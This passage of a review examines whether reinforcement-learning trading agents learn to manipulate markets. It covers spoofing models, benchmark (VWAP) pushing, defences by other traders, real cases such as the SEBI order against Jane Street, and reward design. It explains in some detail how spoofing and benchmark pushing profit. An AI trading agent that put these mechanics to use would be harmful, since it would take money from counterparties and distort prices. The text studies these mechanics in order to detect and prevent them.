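Failed training is common in reinforcement learning, yet most of these papers report none. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* does. Its "rational" agents, whose reward penalised risk and frequent trading, were trained on three cryptocurrencies with each of two learning methods. With one method, the agents for two of the three currencies stopped trading altogether, which the paper treats as a failure of training. It is unclear how often this would recur, because the paper mentions five random seeds per configuration in one place and a single run in another.

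Summaries of this research tend to claim more than the experiments support. *The Agentic Regulator* concludes from a handful of simulations that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents based on language models, presents the higher profit of Byrd's agent as learned manipulation, without mentioning how noisy that result was. The experiments show that several learning methods have found profitable manipulation in markets built to allow it, but nobody has measured how often they fail.

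Measuring this is practical with modest computing power. Zhou and colleagues' full search took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor, and Gufler and colleagues trained 50 separate sets of traders for every combination of stock, wealth and number of traders. Repeating the benchmark experiment a similar number of times for each of several outside position sizes would show how large a position has to be before most agents learn to push the benchmark.

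## Would other traders absorb or undo the manipulation?

The background traders in the benchmark experiments did nothing to counter the manipulation. They were zero-intelligence traders, so a false order couldn't have misled them, but they also couldn't notice when someone kept overpaying or raise their own prices to exploit it.

The answer depends on how the background traders are assumed to behave. The retail traders simulated by Zhou and colleagues mostly followed recent price movements, so they moved the price further in the direction it had been pushed. Traders who read the order book can be misled by it, while traders who know what the asset is worth can profit by pushing the price back.

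### Traders who learn from the order book

The 2017 spoofing model by Wang and Wellman has zero-intelligence traders and belief-learning traders, who use the order book to estimate the chance that a bid at a price P will trade:

chance = (successful bids at P or lower + sell orders at P or lower) / (the same total + unfilled bids at P or higher)

Suppose a trader remembers six successful bids and sell orders at 99 or lower, and two unfilled bids at 99 or higher. It estimates that a bid at 99 has a 6/8, or 75 per cent, chance of being filled. Then a spoofer posts a bid for 200 units at 99. Once the trader counts those units as unfilled, its estimate drops to 6/208, or about 3 per cent. The false order doesn't affect the estimate for a bid at 100, so the trader bids 100 instead.

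Wang and Wellman tested markets with 28 and 65 background traders, each under nine combinations of shock size and reading error. The spoofer arrived after 1,000 of the 10,000 time steps and kept a false bid for 200 units in the book. Without that bid, the book held an average of 12 orders per side in the smaller market and 30 in the larger. They ran each simulation with and without the spoofer, using the same arrivals, private values and readings, so any difference came from the false orders.

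Prices rose in every setting that had belief-learning traders, and rose more in the smaller market. The effect tended to grow when most traders learned from the order book, because each trader's higher bids looked like further evidence of demand. It faded when most were zero-intelligence traders, because they kept quoting the same prices.

The false orders moved money between the two groups and destroyed some of it:

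| Background traders | Change in belief-learning traders' combined surplus | Change in zero-intelligence traders' combined surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | −184 | +19 |
| 65 | −238 | +40 |

The net loss was less than 1 per cent of the background traders' total surplus. The spoofer gained very little. In a version where it bought a unit, spoofed and then sold the unit, it earned 206.1 on average in the smaller market, compared with 201.8 when it waited instead of spoofing.

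An outside position would change that calculation, although this is an inference that the researchers did not test. A trader with 40 contracts on the average price would gain 40 for every point that spoofing added to the average. A false order that is hardly worth posting on its own could therefore be very profitable for that trader.

The traders could also have protected themselves by ignoring the book. A fuller 2021 version of the study, by Wang and Wellman with two co-authors, lists the equilibria for all 18 markets. Some traders used the book in at least one equilibrium in 16 of the markets without a spoofer, and in 14 with one. The share of traders using it usually fell when there was a spoofer, for example from 100 to 87 per cent in the smaller market with low shocks and high noise. In most markets, then, some traders still used the book because they gained more from its information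 than they lost to the spoofer.

### Learning to ignore a false order

Traders can also keep reading the order book, but more carefully. Wang, Hoang and Wellman (2020), in *Learning-Based Trading Strategies in the Face of Market Manipulation*, proposed two changes to the belief-learning strategy. One ignores all orders at a chosen price level, and the other adjusts the trader's final price by a random amount.

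In the 2021 version, ignoring the best bid and the best ask lowered a belief-learning trader's payoff by 8 to 10 points, out of an average of about 650. Ignoring the second-best level, where the spoofer placed its order, had no measurable effect on the payoff. When traders ignored that level, the false order had almost no effect on prices. In equilibrium, the spoofer no longer significantly reduced the background traders' surplus.

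A spoofer could respond by moving its order. The next table gives its average profit against traders who read the whole book:

| Market | No false order | Just behind the best bid | Behind the second-best bid | Behind the third-best bid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low shocks, high noise | 483 | 525 | 494 | 488 |
| Medium shocks, medium noise | 295 | 356 | 312 | 299 |
| High shocks, low noise | 253 | 295 | 264 | 268 |

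Spoofing just behind the best bid added 42 to 61 points, while spoofing one level further down added only 11 to 17. A spoofer that moved down a level to get round the defence would probably earn much less than before, though the researchers tried only a few spoofing strategies.

Under the second change, traders bid slightly more and asked slightly less than their usual rule suggested. They made more trades and higher profits, with or without a spoofer, but were still vulnerable to false orders. Combining the two changes produced the best results.

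Neither defence would work against a manipulator that really buys, because its purchases count towards a VWAP whatever other traders believe.

### A market maker that the spoofer cannot mislead

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, studied how far liquidity protects a market from spoofing. In a liquid market, people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Their simulation had 12 zero-intelligence traders, 12 belief-learning traders, a spoofer and a market maker. The market maker offered to buy at eight prices below its estimate of the asset's final value and to sell at eight prices above it.

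The researchers varied liquidity by changing the market maker's ladder of prices. The gap between its best buying and selling prices was 16, 64 or 256 points, and the steps between its other prices were 10, 50 or 100 points. They simulated each of the nine resulting markets 40,000 times.

The researchers compared three spoofers that each posted a false bid for 200 units and a real offer to sell one unit, but priced the real offer differently. The basic spoofer asked one point more than its estimate of the asset's value. The tuned spoofer used whichever fixed mark-up had earned the most in tests. The third chose its mark-up with a policy trained by reinforcement learning over 2,500 simulations. The researchers had supplied the false order, so the third spoofer did not have to discover spoofing itself.

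These are the tuned spoofer's best mark-ups:

| Gap between best prices | Steps of 10 | Steps of 50 | Steps of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 64 | 40 | 80 | 110 |
| 256 | 100 | 110 | 140 |

Gu and colleagues divide the results into two regimes. In the three most liquid markets, with mark-ups of 10 or 40, the spoofer made many sales at a small profit. In the others it sold about 1.5 fewer units, at a larger profit. They suggest that spoofers switch between the two regimes at some critical level of liquidity. That may be right, but nine markets are too few to rule out a gradual change.

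Gu and colleagues found that spoofing was much less profitable in liquid markets and did less harm, though they show the size of the drop mainly in charts. The tuned spoofer raised the price by about 20 points at its peak in the least liquid market, but barely raised it in the most liquid one. Belief-learning traders lost about 20 points on average at worst. In liquid markets, they even profited from the basic spoofer, because they gained more from its cheap sell offers than they lost to its false bids.

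Updating orders more often also helped spoofers more in liquid markets. In the most liquid market, a spoofer that updated its orders about every 50 steps earned 34.5 per cent more than one that updated them about every 167 steps. The difference was only 12.6 per cent in the least liquid market.

The market maker weakened spoofing in two ways. Its offers near the asset's value gave belief-learning traders evidence that a low bid could still succeed. Those offers also undercut the spoofer's own offer, so buyers misled into bidding higher often traded with the market maker instead of the spoofer.

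Both effects depend on the market maker knowing what the asset is worth. In this model, it observes the fundamental value without error and does not learn from the order book. A market maker that set its prices partly by the demand it saw there might raise all its quotes in response to the false bid, which could make spoofing more profitable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a well-informed market maker helps, but weaker evidence that liquidity protects a market regardless of who provides it.

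The same ladder would probably also limit a benchmark manipulator, though nobody appears to have tested this. Suppose 24 other trades take place at the asset's value, and a trader with 40 contracts on the VWAP buys all eight units the market maker offers. For each point it overpays, the trader gains 40/32 = 1.25 points on its contracts. In the most liquid market, the eight offers are between 8 and 78 points above value, so the trader overpays by 344 in total and nets 86. In the least liquid market, they are between 128 and 828 points above value, and the trader nets 956. Greater liquidity cuts the profit by about nine-tenths, but manipulation is still profitable because the trader has more contracts than there are trades.

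### How fast real traders reverse a push

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a field experiment to measure how real traders respond when someone moves a price for no good reason. They traded in 817 prediction markets, where people bet on future events, on the platform Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. The price of a "yes" share in these markets can be read as the probability of an event. Rasooly and Rozzi chose at random whether to raise this price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points or leave it alone.

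The gap between the raised and lowered groups was 10 points at first, and it closed slowly:

| Time since the trade | Gap in percentage points | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

(If the 60-day figures leave out markets that had already been settled, the gap is 5.9 points and the share reversed is 41 per cent.)

Traders reversed more of the price change in busy markets. After a week, they had reversed 51 per cent of it in markets with more recent trading, compared with 19 per cent in the rest. The figure was 47 per cent where the forecasting site Metaculus had a forecast for the same question, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. An outside estimate makes it easier to tell that a price is wrong. Without one, traders may assume that whoever moved the price had information they lacked.

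Most of these markets were small, with an average of 27 traders. A formula set the prices, so a price stayed where the last trade left it until someone spent money to move it. Manifold used its own currency, which traders could turn into charitable donations but not cash, but a follow-up in 110 markets with a currency that could be exchanged for dollars gave similar results. In markets with trading in the previous day, traders reversed 43 per cent of the change in the follow-up and 51 per cent in the main experiment.

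Rasooly and Rozzi contrast their findings with Camerer's (1998) racetrack experiment, where the effect of large bets seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. The comparison is uneven because Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi also suggest that racetrack bettors may agree more closely on what the odds should be. Traders in a major commodity probably resemble those bettors more than they resemble Manifold's users, so they might correct a price far faster.

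Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found a similar role for learning speed in an agent-based simulation of election betting. A large trader with a mistaken view shifted the price roughly in proportion to its share of the market's money. The shift lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to change their minds. In the model, each trader updates its estimate like this:

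new estimate = s × old estimate + (1 − s) × latest reading

The constant s measures stubbornness and averages 0.3. If a trader's estimate is wrong by 10 points and its later readings are accurate, the error shrinks to about 0.3 points after three updates. With s at 0.9, the error would still be 7.3 points.

### When the price recovers too late

Other traders limit the harm from benchmark manipulation only to the extent that they reverse the price change before the benchmark fixes the payment. If the price returns to normal even a second later, that doesn't help whoever had to pay the manipulator.

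In the earlier order book example, trader M lost 30 dollars on overpriced units when the price fell all the way back, but gained 60 on its contracts. If the price had stayed high for a while, M could have resold some units at a better price and lost less. A quick reversal therefore makes manipulation more expensive but doesn't undo the contract payment.

Something very similar seems to have happened with Bitcoin. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays one dollar if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50 per cent in the ten seconds before each settlement. Within ten seconds after settlement, too late to change the payout, the price reversed about a quarter of its last-moment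 movement when the bet had been close, and about a tenth otherwise.

The researchers classed 821 accounts as likely manipulators and estimated that these accounts made $8.2 million over two months, mostly at the expense of retail traders. They selected the accounts partly by profit, so some of that total may be due to luck. The rise in trading just before settlement is stronger evidence of manipulation because it doesn't depend on who made money.

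In August 2026, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the final 60 seconds. Pushing the price in only the last ten seconds then had a sixth of its former effect on the settlement price. Pushing it earlier would give other traders time to reverse the move before the averaging period ended. After the change, the unusual trading before settlement largely disappeared.

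Traders can also defend themselves by expecting manipulation. In a theoretical model by Dai and colleagues, Bitcoin's market maker knows that some late purchases are attempts to influence the settlement, so it raises its price less in response to them. This makes each attempt less effective, and the manipulator does best by acting only some of the time. Under the paper's formulas and illustrative values, the manipulator accounts for about 4 per cent of contract purchases.

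In this model the other traders absorb much of the manipulation, but at the expense of people who buy the contract for ordinary reasons. Because the market maker partly discounts every late purchase, the price recovers less often after an early fall. An ordinary buyer who bets on a rise therefore wins 47 per cent of the time instead of 50, while still paying 50 cents for the contract.

### Who would trade against a benchmark manipulator?

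According to a well-known argument, manipulation attracts traders who counteract it. A manipulator trades at bad prices, so anyone who knows the asset's real value can profit by taking the other side. Hanson and Oprea (2009), as summarised by Dai and colleagues, showed that this extra reward for informed trading can even make a prediction market's price more accurate.

The argument is weaker for a VWAP, because a trade at a bad price becomes part of the benchmark. A well-informed trader who sells to the manipulator makes a profit, as the background traders did in the benchmark model, but also helps raise the average.

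The rest of this section is inferred from the earlier examples, not from experiments that tested it. If the manipulator bids 102,000 for units worth 100,000, a trader that learned to recognise this bidder might ask 101,900 for units it would otherwise have sold at 100,500. That would cost the manipulator more, but it would also push the benchmark higher. If many such traders competed to sell, they would undercut each other until their offers were close to 100,000 again, so the manipulator would have to buy more units to have the same effect.

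With 40 contracts and 24 other trades at fair value, the manipulator profits most by buying seven units at its inflated price, and it loses money if it buys more than 16. But the other traders can't force it to buy that many, because it can stop bidding.

If a benchmark instead uses the price at a single moment, the manipulator has to keep that price high by buying from everyone willing to sell at it. Well-funded arbitrageurs could therefore defeat the manipulation if they arrived in time, but on Polymarket they would have had only a few seconds.

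Ordinary arbitrageurs also have no reason to push a VWAP below its fair value. Their trades at fair value dilute the manipulator's overpriced trades, but to cancel the effect completely, someone would have to trade below fair value. The obvious candidate is a trader on the other side of the contracts, who gains when the benchmark falls.

Take two traders with positions of +40 and −40, and use the simple formula from the section on when a push pays. A push of 200 points gains its maker 400 on the contracts, costs it 200 in trading losses and takes 400 from the other trader. If the two pushes don't otherwise affect each other, the first trader's results are:

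| | Rival pushes | Rival does not push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trader pushes | −200 | +200 |
| First trader does not push | −400 | 0 |

Each trader does better by pushing the benchmark, whatever the other does. The benchmark ends up about where it should be, but both traders lose 200, which goes to the people they traded with or is wasted. Two learning agents might reach this outcome, or one might learn faster and profit for a while.

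This balance also requires the two positions to be similar in size. Suppose 40 people hold one contract each on the losing side. By the same formula, each would gain at most 0.125 by pushing back, so even a tiny trading fee would make it pointless. A manipulator with many small counterparties could therefore meet almost no opposition, even though their combined position matches its own.

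## How far do the results carry over to real markets?

Real traders clearly have a motive to manipulate benchmarks and linked markets. There is much less evidence about whether agents trained the way firms train them would find the strategy, and the simulated profits give little indication of how much a real manipulator would earn.

### Real cases

In November 2014, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission ordered five banks to pay more than $1.4 billion for attempting to manipulate foreign-exchange benchmarks. If a bank has agreed to sell a customer euros at the benchmark rate, it profits if the rate rises after it has bought them. Traders at the banks used private chat rooms to share information about customers' orders and coordinate their trading, so people devised this strategy. According to Zhang, US regulators often rely on such chat messages to prove manipulation.

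India's case against the trading firm Jane Street is closer to the experiments. In July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, accused the firm of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) describes the firm's trading on 17 January 2024, when a set of options on the index expired:

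| | Shares and futures | Index options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | Bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth | Built a bet on a fall, equivalent to selling 321.1 billion rupees' worth of shares |
| Afternoon | Sold 53.7 billion rupees' worth | Closed part of the bet and let the rest expire |
| Result for the day | Lost 0.6 billion rupees | Made 7.3 billion rupees |

SEBI alleges that the morning purchases held the index up, which made it cheaper to bet on a fall, and that the afternoon sales then pushed the index down, so the bet paid off. The agent in the benchmark experiment started with a fixed number of contracts, whereas Jane Street allegedly moved prices twice, first to build its position cheaply and then to profit from it.

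The bet was larger than the day's total trading in the 12 banks' shares, which was 292 billion rupees. Real positions can therefore be large enough to meet the earlier condition for overpaying to be profitable.

SEBI found a pattern more like the benchmark experiment in Jane Street's trading on 10 July 2024. Jane Street ended the day with options equivalent to a 441.5 billion rupee bet on a fall, and it sold 28 billion rupees' worth of shares and futures in the last hour. The options' settlement price depends on the volume-weighted average price over the last half hour.

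Jane Street denies manipulation. It told SEBI that it traded the shares and futures to "remove unwanted delta", meaning to reduce its exposure to moves in the index. Buying shares offsets a bet that they will fall, but the January purchases offset only about a seventh of the bet, and the firm sold them the same day.

A lawyer for Jane Street also told an appeals tribunal that the index stocks rose when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). SEBI's figures for 10 July give this some support. Futures on eight of 11 banks, and on the index, were higher at the end of the firm's selling period than at the start, although the order describes a sharp fall in the index. The rise does not rule out manipulation, because prices might have risen further without the sales.

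SEBI tried to separate Jane Street's effect on prices from everyone else's by adding up the price changes at each side's trades. For ICICI Bank, whose shares cost about 990 rupees, this attributes a rise of 1,653 rupees to Jane Street's purchases that January morning and a fall of 1,659 to everyone else's trades. Neither figure can be how far the price would have moved without the other side. If a buyer pays 990.10 and then a seller accepts 990.00, and this happens 1,000 times, the buyers' trades add up to a rise of 100 rupees and the sellers' to a fall of 100, but the price ends where it started. The calculation is good evidence that Jane Street bought aggressively, but not of how far it moved the price.

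SEBI calls the scheme "intentional" and "well-planned", so it blames the people at the firm. SEBI began its inquiry after press reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its proprietary Indian options strategies without permission.

The case is unresolved. Jane Street deposited the 48.4 billion rupees (about 503 million dollars) that SEBI calls unlawful gains, which ended its trading ban, but by early October 2026 it had not resumed trading in India. On 21 October, the tribunal reserved its decision on whether the firm can see more of SEBI's records (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). SEBI said it was still investigating. Jane Street has argued that earlier reviews by SEBI and the exchange found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

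In September 2026, SEBI made a similar accusation against two related Indian firms, alleging that they distorted prices with futures trades and profited on options (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026).

### The dispute over the VIX

Manipulation is harder to establish when nobody knows who was trading. The VIX index measures how volatile traders expect US shares to be, and the exchange company Cboe calculates it from options on the S&P 500 share index. Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading in these options jumps when contracts on the VIX settle. The jump occurs only in the options that enter the calculation, and is larger in those that influence the result more.

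According to BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?*, Cboe's innocent explanation for the jump is that traders are replacing their VIX futures with options. These traders might well choose the same options that the VIX uses, so the jump alone does not prove manipulation. Griffin and Shams also tested whether the evidence could be explained by hedging or by traders gathering to trade when the market is busy, partly by looking at a similar European contract with a different settlement procedure. They concluded that manipulation fitted the evidence better than either explanation.

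US court rulings have not settled whether anyone manipulated the VIX or, if someone did, whether a person or a program devised the strategy. In 2022, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit against Cboe because the investors had not adequately alleged intent, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Exchange Act Claim Against Owner Of Options Exchange*. In January 2026, the same court upheld the dismissal of two lawsuits against Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other firms because one plaintiff had sued too late and the other had not adequately alleged an injury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Barclays Duck Appeal Over VIX Manipulation Claim* (2026).

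The two later lawsuits alleged something close to cross-market spoofing. The plaintiffs said that the firms briefly posted quotes on S&P 500 options to influence the VIX, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *LJM Partners, Ltd. v. Does*. Unlike an average of trades, the published VIX uses the midpoint between buying and selling quotes, so a quote can move it without any trade. (Contracts on the VIX settle on a separate figure that does use trades.)

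### Estimating the incentive from market data

Court cases cover only manipulation that somebody noticed. Zhang's 2018 draft proposes a way to estimate the incentive to manipulate any market, whether or not anyone has done so.

The method starts from what Zhang calls a trader's capacity share. Suppose that when the price of gold falls by a dollar, one dealer wants to buy 10 more bars and all the dealers together want 100 more. Its capacity share is 10/100, or 0.1. In Zhang's model, this dealer buys about 0.1 extra bars for each contract it holds, so with 50 contracts it would buy about five extra bars to raise the benchmark. A dealer with a small share has many competitors and therefore little to gain from pushing the benchmark.

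Regulators often don't have the data to estimate every trader's share. Zhang therefore proposes a "manipulation index", which needs only the total volume of contracts, the total volume of trade in the underlying asset and the largest trader's capacity share. Under certain assumptions, the square of the index is roughly the largest fraction of the benchmark's variance that manipulation could account for, so an index of 0.2 would mean at most about 4 per cent of the variance.

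Zhang used bids from London's twice-daily gold auction to estimate how manipulable that benchmark would be if traders used it to settle gold futures. Even if the bidders held contracts on 5 to 10 times as much gold as they traded in the auction, manipulation would add variance equal to only about 4 to 15 per cent of the normal variance between auctions.

For the VIX, by contrast, Zhang estimated that manipulation would add about 22 times as much variance as real changes in volatility, which would make the settlement figure mostly noise. This prediction assumes that traders manipulate whenever it is profitable in the model, so it is better evidence that the VIX is easy to manipulate than of how much manipulation takes place.

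### How would a real agent learn it?

The banks and Jane Street show that people have reasons to use these strategies. Whether a program would discover them depends partly on how its owner trains it:

| Training method | How the market responds | What the agent could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded prices | It does not respond | No strategy that relies on moving the price |
| Recorded orders in a working order book | The agent uses up recorded orders, but the recorded traders never change their plans | To push an average price |
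| Programmed traders | As the designer's rules or training dictate | Any strategy that works on those traders |
| Live trading | Real traders respond | Any strategy that works, but experiments cost real money |

An agent can learn more from recorded orders than from recorded prices. Suppose the record contains an offer to sell at 101, another at 102 and then a purchase. If the agent takes the offer at 101, the recorded buyer has to pay 102. The agent can therefore raise a benchmark calculated from the simulated trades, even though nobody in the record reacts to it. If its reward included contracts on that benchmark, it could learn to overpay. But it could not learn to spoof, because the recorded traders would send the same orders whether or not it posted a false bid.

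The agent would misjudge how much it costs to push the price, because recorded sellers don't react to its buying. Real sellers might raise their prices when they notice an eager buyer, in which case the agent's estimate would be too low, or they might offer more to sell, in which case it would be too high.

Byrd first tested a TD3 agent on recorded Nasdaq orders alone, using the simulator that can mix them with programmed traders. The agent had no outside position and tried only to make money. In 480 tests on later data from the same day, it made an average of 42 cents per test, with a standard deviation of 394 dollars. It lost 397 dollars or more in a quarter of the tests and made at least 391 dollars in another quarter.

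Byrd emphasises the median result, a profit of 357 dollars. But judging by the figures, most tests ended with a gain or loss of somewhat under 400 dollars, as would happen if the agent usually picked a direction and held its position. If so, the median shows only that it picked the right direction slightly more than half the time. An agent that has this much trouble learning ordinary trading from real orders might also fail to learn that moving a benchmark brings a small gain.

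The programmed traders Byrd added lost money on average against the recorded orders, and lost more once the agent had finished training. Real traders who lost money that consistently would probably go out of business. An agent could therefore learn to exploit opponents it would rarely meet in a real market.

*A Financial Market Simulation Environment for Trading Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mascioli, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PyMarketSim, a new version of the benchmark study's simulator. It uses no recorded orders, and its traders can be learning agents as well as programmed ones. The researchers train a new strategy against the current mix of traders, add it to the list of available strategies, find a new equilibrium, and repeat. A manipulator in such a market could face opponents that had learned to respond to it, although the published experiments cover a single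 asset and don't include a manipulator.

The two simulators also calculate rewards differently. Byrd's agent earns a reward when its portfolio rises in value at current market prices. Suppose a similar agent holds 1,000 shares, the last price was 100.00 dollars, and the reward uses the latest price. If the agent buys 10 more shares at 100.10, its existing shares gain 100 dollars on paper. It could learn to push prices for paper profits that would disappear when it tried to sell. It would then have a motive to manipulate even without an outside position.

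PyMarketSim can value an agent's holdings at the asset's final fundamental value, which the simulator knows but the agent doesn't. Real firms don't know that value, so the reward for an agent trading in a real market has to use market prices, which are noisier and which the agent's own trades may have distorted.

An agent trained in a live market would learn from real reactions, but this could take a long time. In the study by Tsaknaki and colleagues, the agent that found a profitable round trip trained for 500 episodes. If each episode were one daily settlement, 500 would take about two years. With Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which settle 288 times a day, they would take less than two days. Contracts that settle frequently therefore give a learning agent many more chances to discover manipulation. Random price movements can still hide the profit, as they did in that study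 at the highest volatility.

### Do trading firms use reinforcement learning this way?

Other firms besides Hudson River Trading are interested in reinforcement learning. Mascioli and colleagues report that JP Morgan's AI research group has supported ABIDES, a widely used market simulator. Simudyne, which makes market simulators, has used reinforcement learning to time the many small orders that make up a large trade.

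*Right Place, Right Time* (Olby, Bacalum et al., 2025) describes Simudyne's experiment, in which the agent set the average timing and spread of its orders within a fixed template rather than choosing each order freely. The total quantity was always 5,000 units. The researchers chose this design partly so that people could understand what the agent was doing.

An agent with so few choices can do little to manipulate a market. It cannot buy in the morning and sell in the afternoon, as Jane Street did. It could still time its purchases for a settlement window, but only if its reward included a position that gained from a higher benchmark. Simudyne's agent instead tried to reduce trading costs, including those caused by its own effect on the price.

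These examples show that firms are interested in the technique, but not how many let a learning agent choose its own orders in a live market.

### What the simulations leave out

The benchmark models leave out many features of real markets. Some of these omissions make manipulation look more profitable than it would be in practice, and others probably make it look less profitable.

The benchmark models charge no trading fees, so they overstate the profit, but this matters little for a very large position. On 17 January 2024, Jane Street traded 106.6 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures and made a net profit of about 6.7 billion rupees. Extra fees would have wiped out that profit only if they exceeded 6 per cent of the value traded.

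In Wang and Wellman's model, the spoofer reacts without delay, which makes spoofing look safer than it is. Delays should matter less to someone pushing an average over several minutes, and might even help if the traders who would correct the price arrive after the benchmark is final. Byrd's simulator includes message delays and measures how long each agent takes to decide, so a slow neural network reacts late.

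In the 2019 benchmark model, everyone trades one unit at a time, and the manipulator places about one order in eleven. On the morning of 17 January, Jane Street made 16 to 25 per cent of all share purchases in ten of the eleven banks whose shares it bought. The model therefore probably understates what a large firm can do, although it also leaves out large sellers who could meet the extra demand.

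**Surveillance.** Nobody in the benchmark models detects or punishes manipulation, so the models overstate how much profit a firm could expect to keep. The omission may have less effect on what an agent learns. India's National Stock Exchange warned Jane Street in February 2025, over a year after the January 2024 trades, and SEBI's order came five months later. An agent rewarded during the trading day can't connect a penalty to trades it made 18 months earlier unless its designer builds the risk into the reward.

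The benchmark models have one market, but the same share or currency often trades in several. If the price rises in one market, sellers from the others can take advantage and bring it back down, which would make manipulation more expensive than in the models. However, a benchmark that uses prices from only one small market can be cheap to move even when total trading across all markets is large.

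The background traders in the benchmark models never mistake the manipulator's purchases for a sign of new information. If real traders did, they would raise their own bids and help push up the price at no cost to the manipulator. The slow corrections on the prediction platform Manifold suggest that this can happen, at least in small markets, so the models may understate the profit from manipulation.

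Manipulation is probably more profitable for a trader that can add to its position when the price is favourable, which the simulated trader cannot do.

It is hard to say how these errors add up, but comparing the simple formula for a push with SEBI's figures gives some idea of how wrong a model can be. In the formula, the most profitable push always gains twice what it costs. In SEBI's figures for 17 January, the gain on options was about 12 times the loss on shares and futures. Over the 15 days on which SEBI found the same pattern, the gain was almost 20 times the loss (39.1 billion rupees against 2.0 billion).

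There are several possible explanations. Some of the options profit may have come from a fall that would have happened anyway, since the index had already dropped sharply at the opening after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. SEBI also began its search with Jane Street's most profitable days, so the ratio is probably higher than on a typical expiry day. The firm may also have pushed less than would have been most profitable. Under the formula, a push one-sixth as large as the most profitable one gains 12 times its cost. Finally, the firm could have recovered much of what it paid for its shares by reselling them at market prices.

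The simulations are therefore more useful for identifying what makes manipulation profitable than for predicting how much it would earn. A larger outside position should strengthen the incentive to manipulate in almost any market, but the 2019 model's best price shift of 2,500 points does not generalize.

### What validation can show

Researchers often check a simulator by comparing its prices with stylized facts, statistical patterns that appear in many real markets. For example, extreme price changes are more common than a bell curve would predict, and large changes tend to cluster.

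These patterns can change as markets do. *Microstructure and Macrobehavior in the Modern U.S. Equity Market* (Ratliff-Crain, 2026) tested a well-known 2001 list of 11 stylized facts on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, using data from 101 trading days in 2018 and 2019. It found support for eight of the facts and none for the other three, so a simulator that reproduced the whole list would not match that market.

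A simulator that matches real market data perfectly may still be unsuitable for studying manipulation, because manipulation depends on how the market responds when someone interferes. For example, a replay of recorded orders with no agent in it reproduces every stylized fact of that day, but its traders could not respond if an agent were added.

Checking how the simulated price responds to orders is more useful. Olby and colleagues did some of this for Hang Seng index futures, using data from two days in September 2023. Their simulator reproduces the usual patterns in prices and orders. It also includes a measured relationship between excess buying in each second and the change in price. The price change grows with excess buying raised to a power of about 0.7.

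This figure, 0.7, is higher than the exponent of 0.1 that Tsaknaki and colleagues used to study the round-trip strategy. Putting it in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, reduces the best expected profit to about 1/1,600 of its former value. The two exponents aren't strictly comparable, since one describes the lasting effect of a single trade and the other describes the effect of everyone's orders over one second. But the comparison shows how much a simulated profit can depend on one number that researchers could measure.

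A reactive simulator also lets Olby and colleagues measure their agent's effect by comparing prices with and without its trades, which SEBI could not do. The result matches the effect in a real market only if the simulated traders react as real ones would, and two days of ordinary trading contain little evidence about how traders react to a deliberate attempt to move prices.

Another test is to rebuild a model independently, as Ratliff-Crain did with Wah and Wellman's simulation of a trader that profits from slow communication between two exchanges. The rebuilt version reproduced most of the qualitative behaviour but differed in some details. In an extended version, changing the information traders saw and acted on materially affected how the whole market behaved. Conclusions from a single-market model may therefore change when trading is spread across several exchanges.

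Wah originally wrote MarketSim, the software later used for the benchmark experiment, to study this kind of trader. The successful replication is mildly reassuring about that family of models, but it did not test benchmark manipulation. A replication can also show that a result follows from a model's rules, but not that real traders behave that way.

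## What would stop a learning agent from manipulating a benchmark?

In the 2021 draft of the benchmark experiment, Barr and colleagues suggest excluding outside positions, such as the agent's 40 contracts, from the reward. This is the most direct remedy, but a firm could easily restore the motive to manipulate without noticing. Other options are to penalise suspicious orders, calculate the benchmark differently or change the law.

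### Leaving the position out of the reward

The manipulator in the model by Shearer and colleagues would have the same objective as any other trader if its payoff did not include the term ψβ. In the earlier training example, the reward for the overpriced purchase was +4,500 with the contracts. Without them, it would be −1,500, so training would make the agent less likely to place such bids.

This removes only the motive to move the benchmark. Agents with no outside position have still learned to exploit trend-followers and concave price impact.

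The motive could also return in several ways. What follows is inference, since the experiments did not test it.

Suppose a company trains 20 agents on trading profit alone, then keeps the one that made the company the most money overall, including its 40 contracts. Training is partly random, so some agents bid slightly higher than others. Suppose the price shifts they cause vary around zero with a standard deviation of 50 points. The largest upward shift among the 20 would typically be about 93 points. In the simple formula for a push, that agent gains 186 on the contracts and loses 43 in trading, so the company keeps it. If the company then trains 20 variants of the winner with the same spread, the next winner will be close to the most profitable shift of 200. Selection has the same effect as rewarding agents for pushing the benchmark, even though they were trained only on trading profit.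 Mizuta's genetic algorithm found its pump-and-dump by selection alone.

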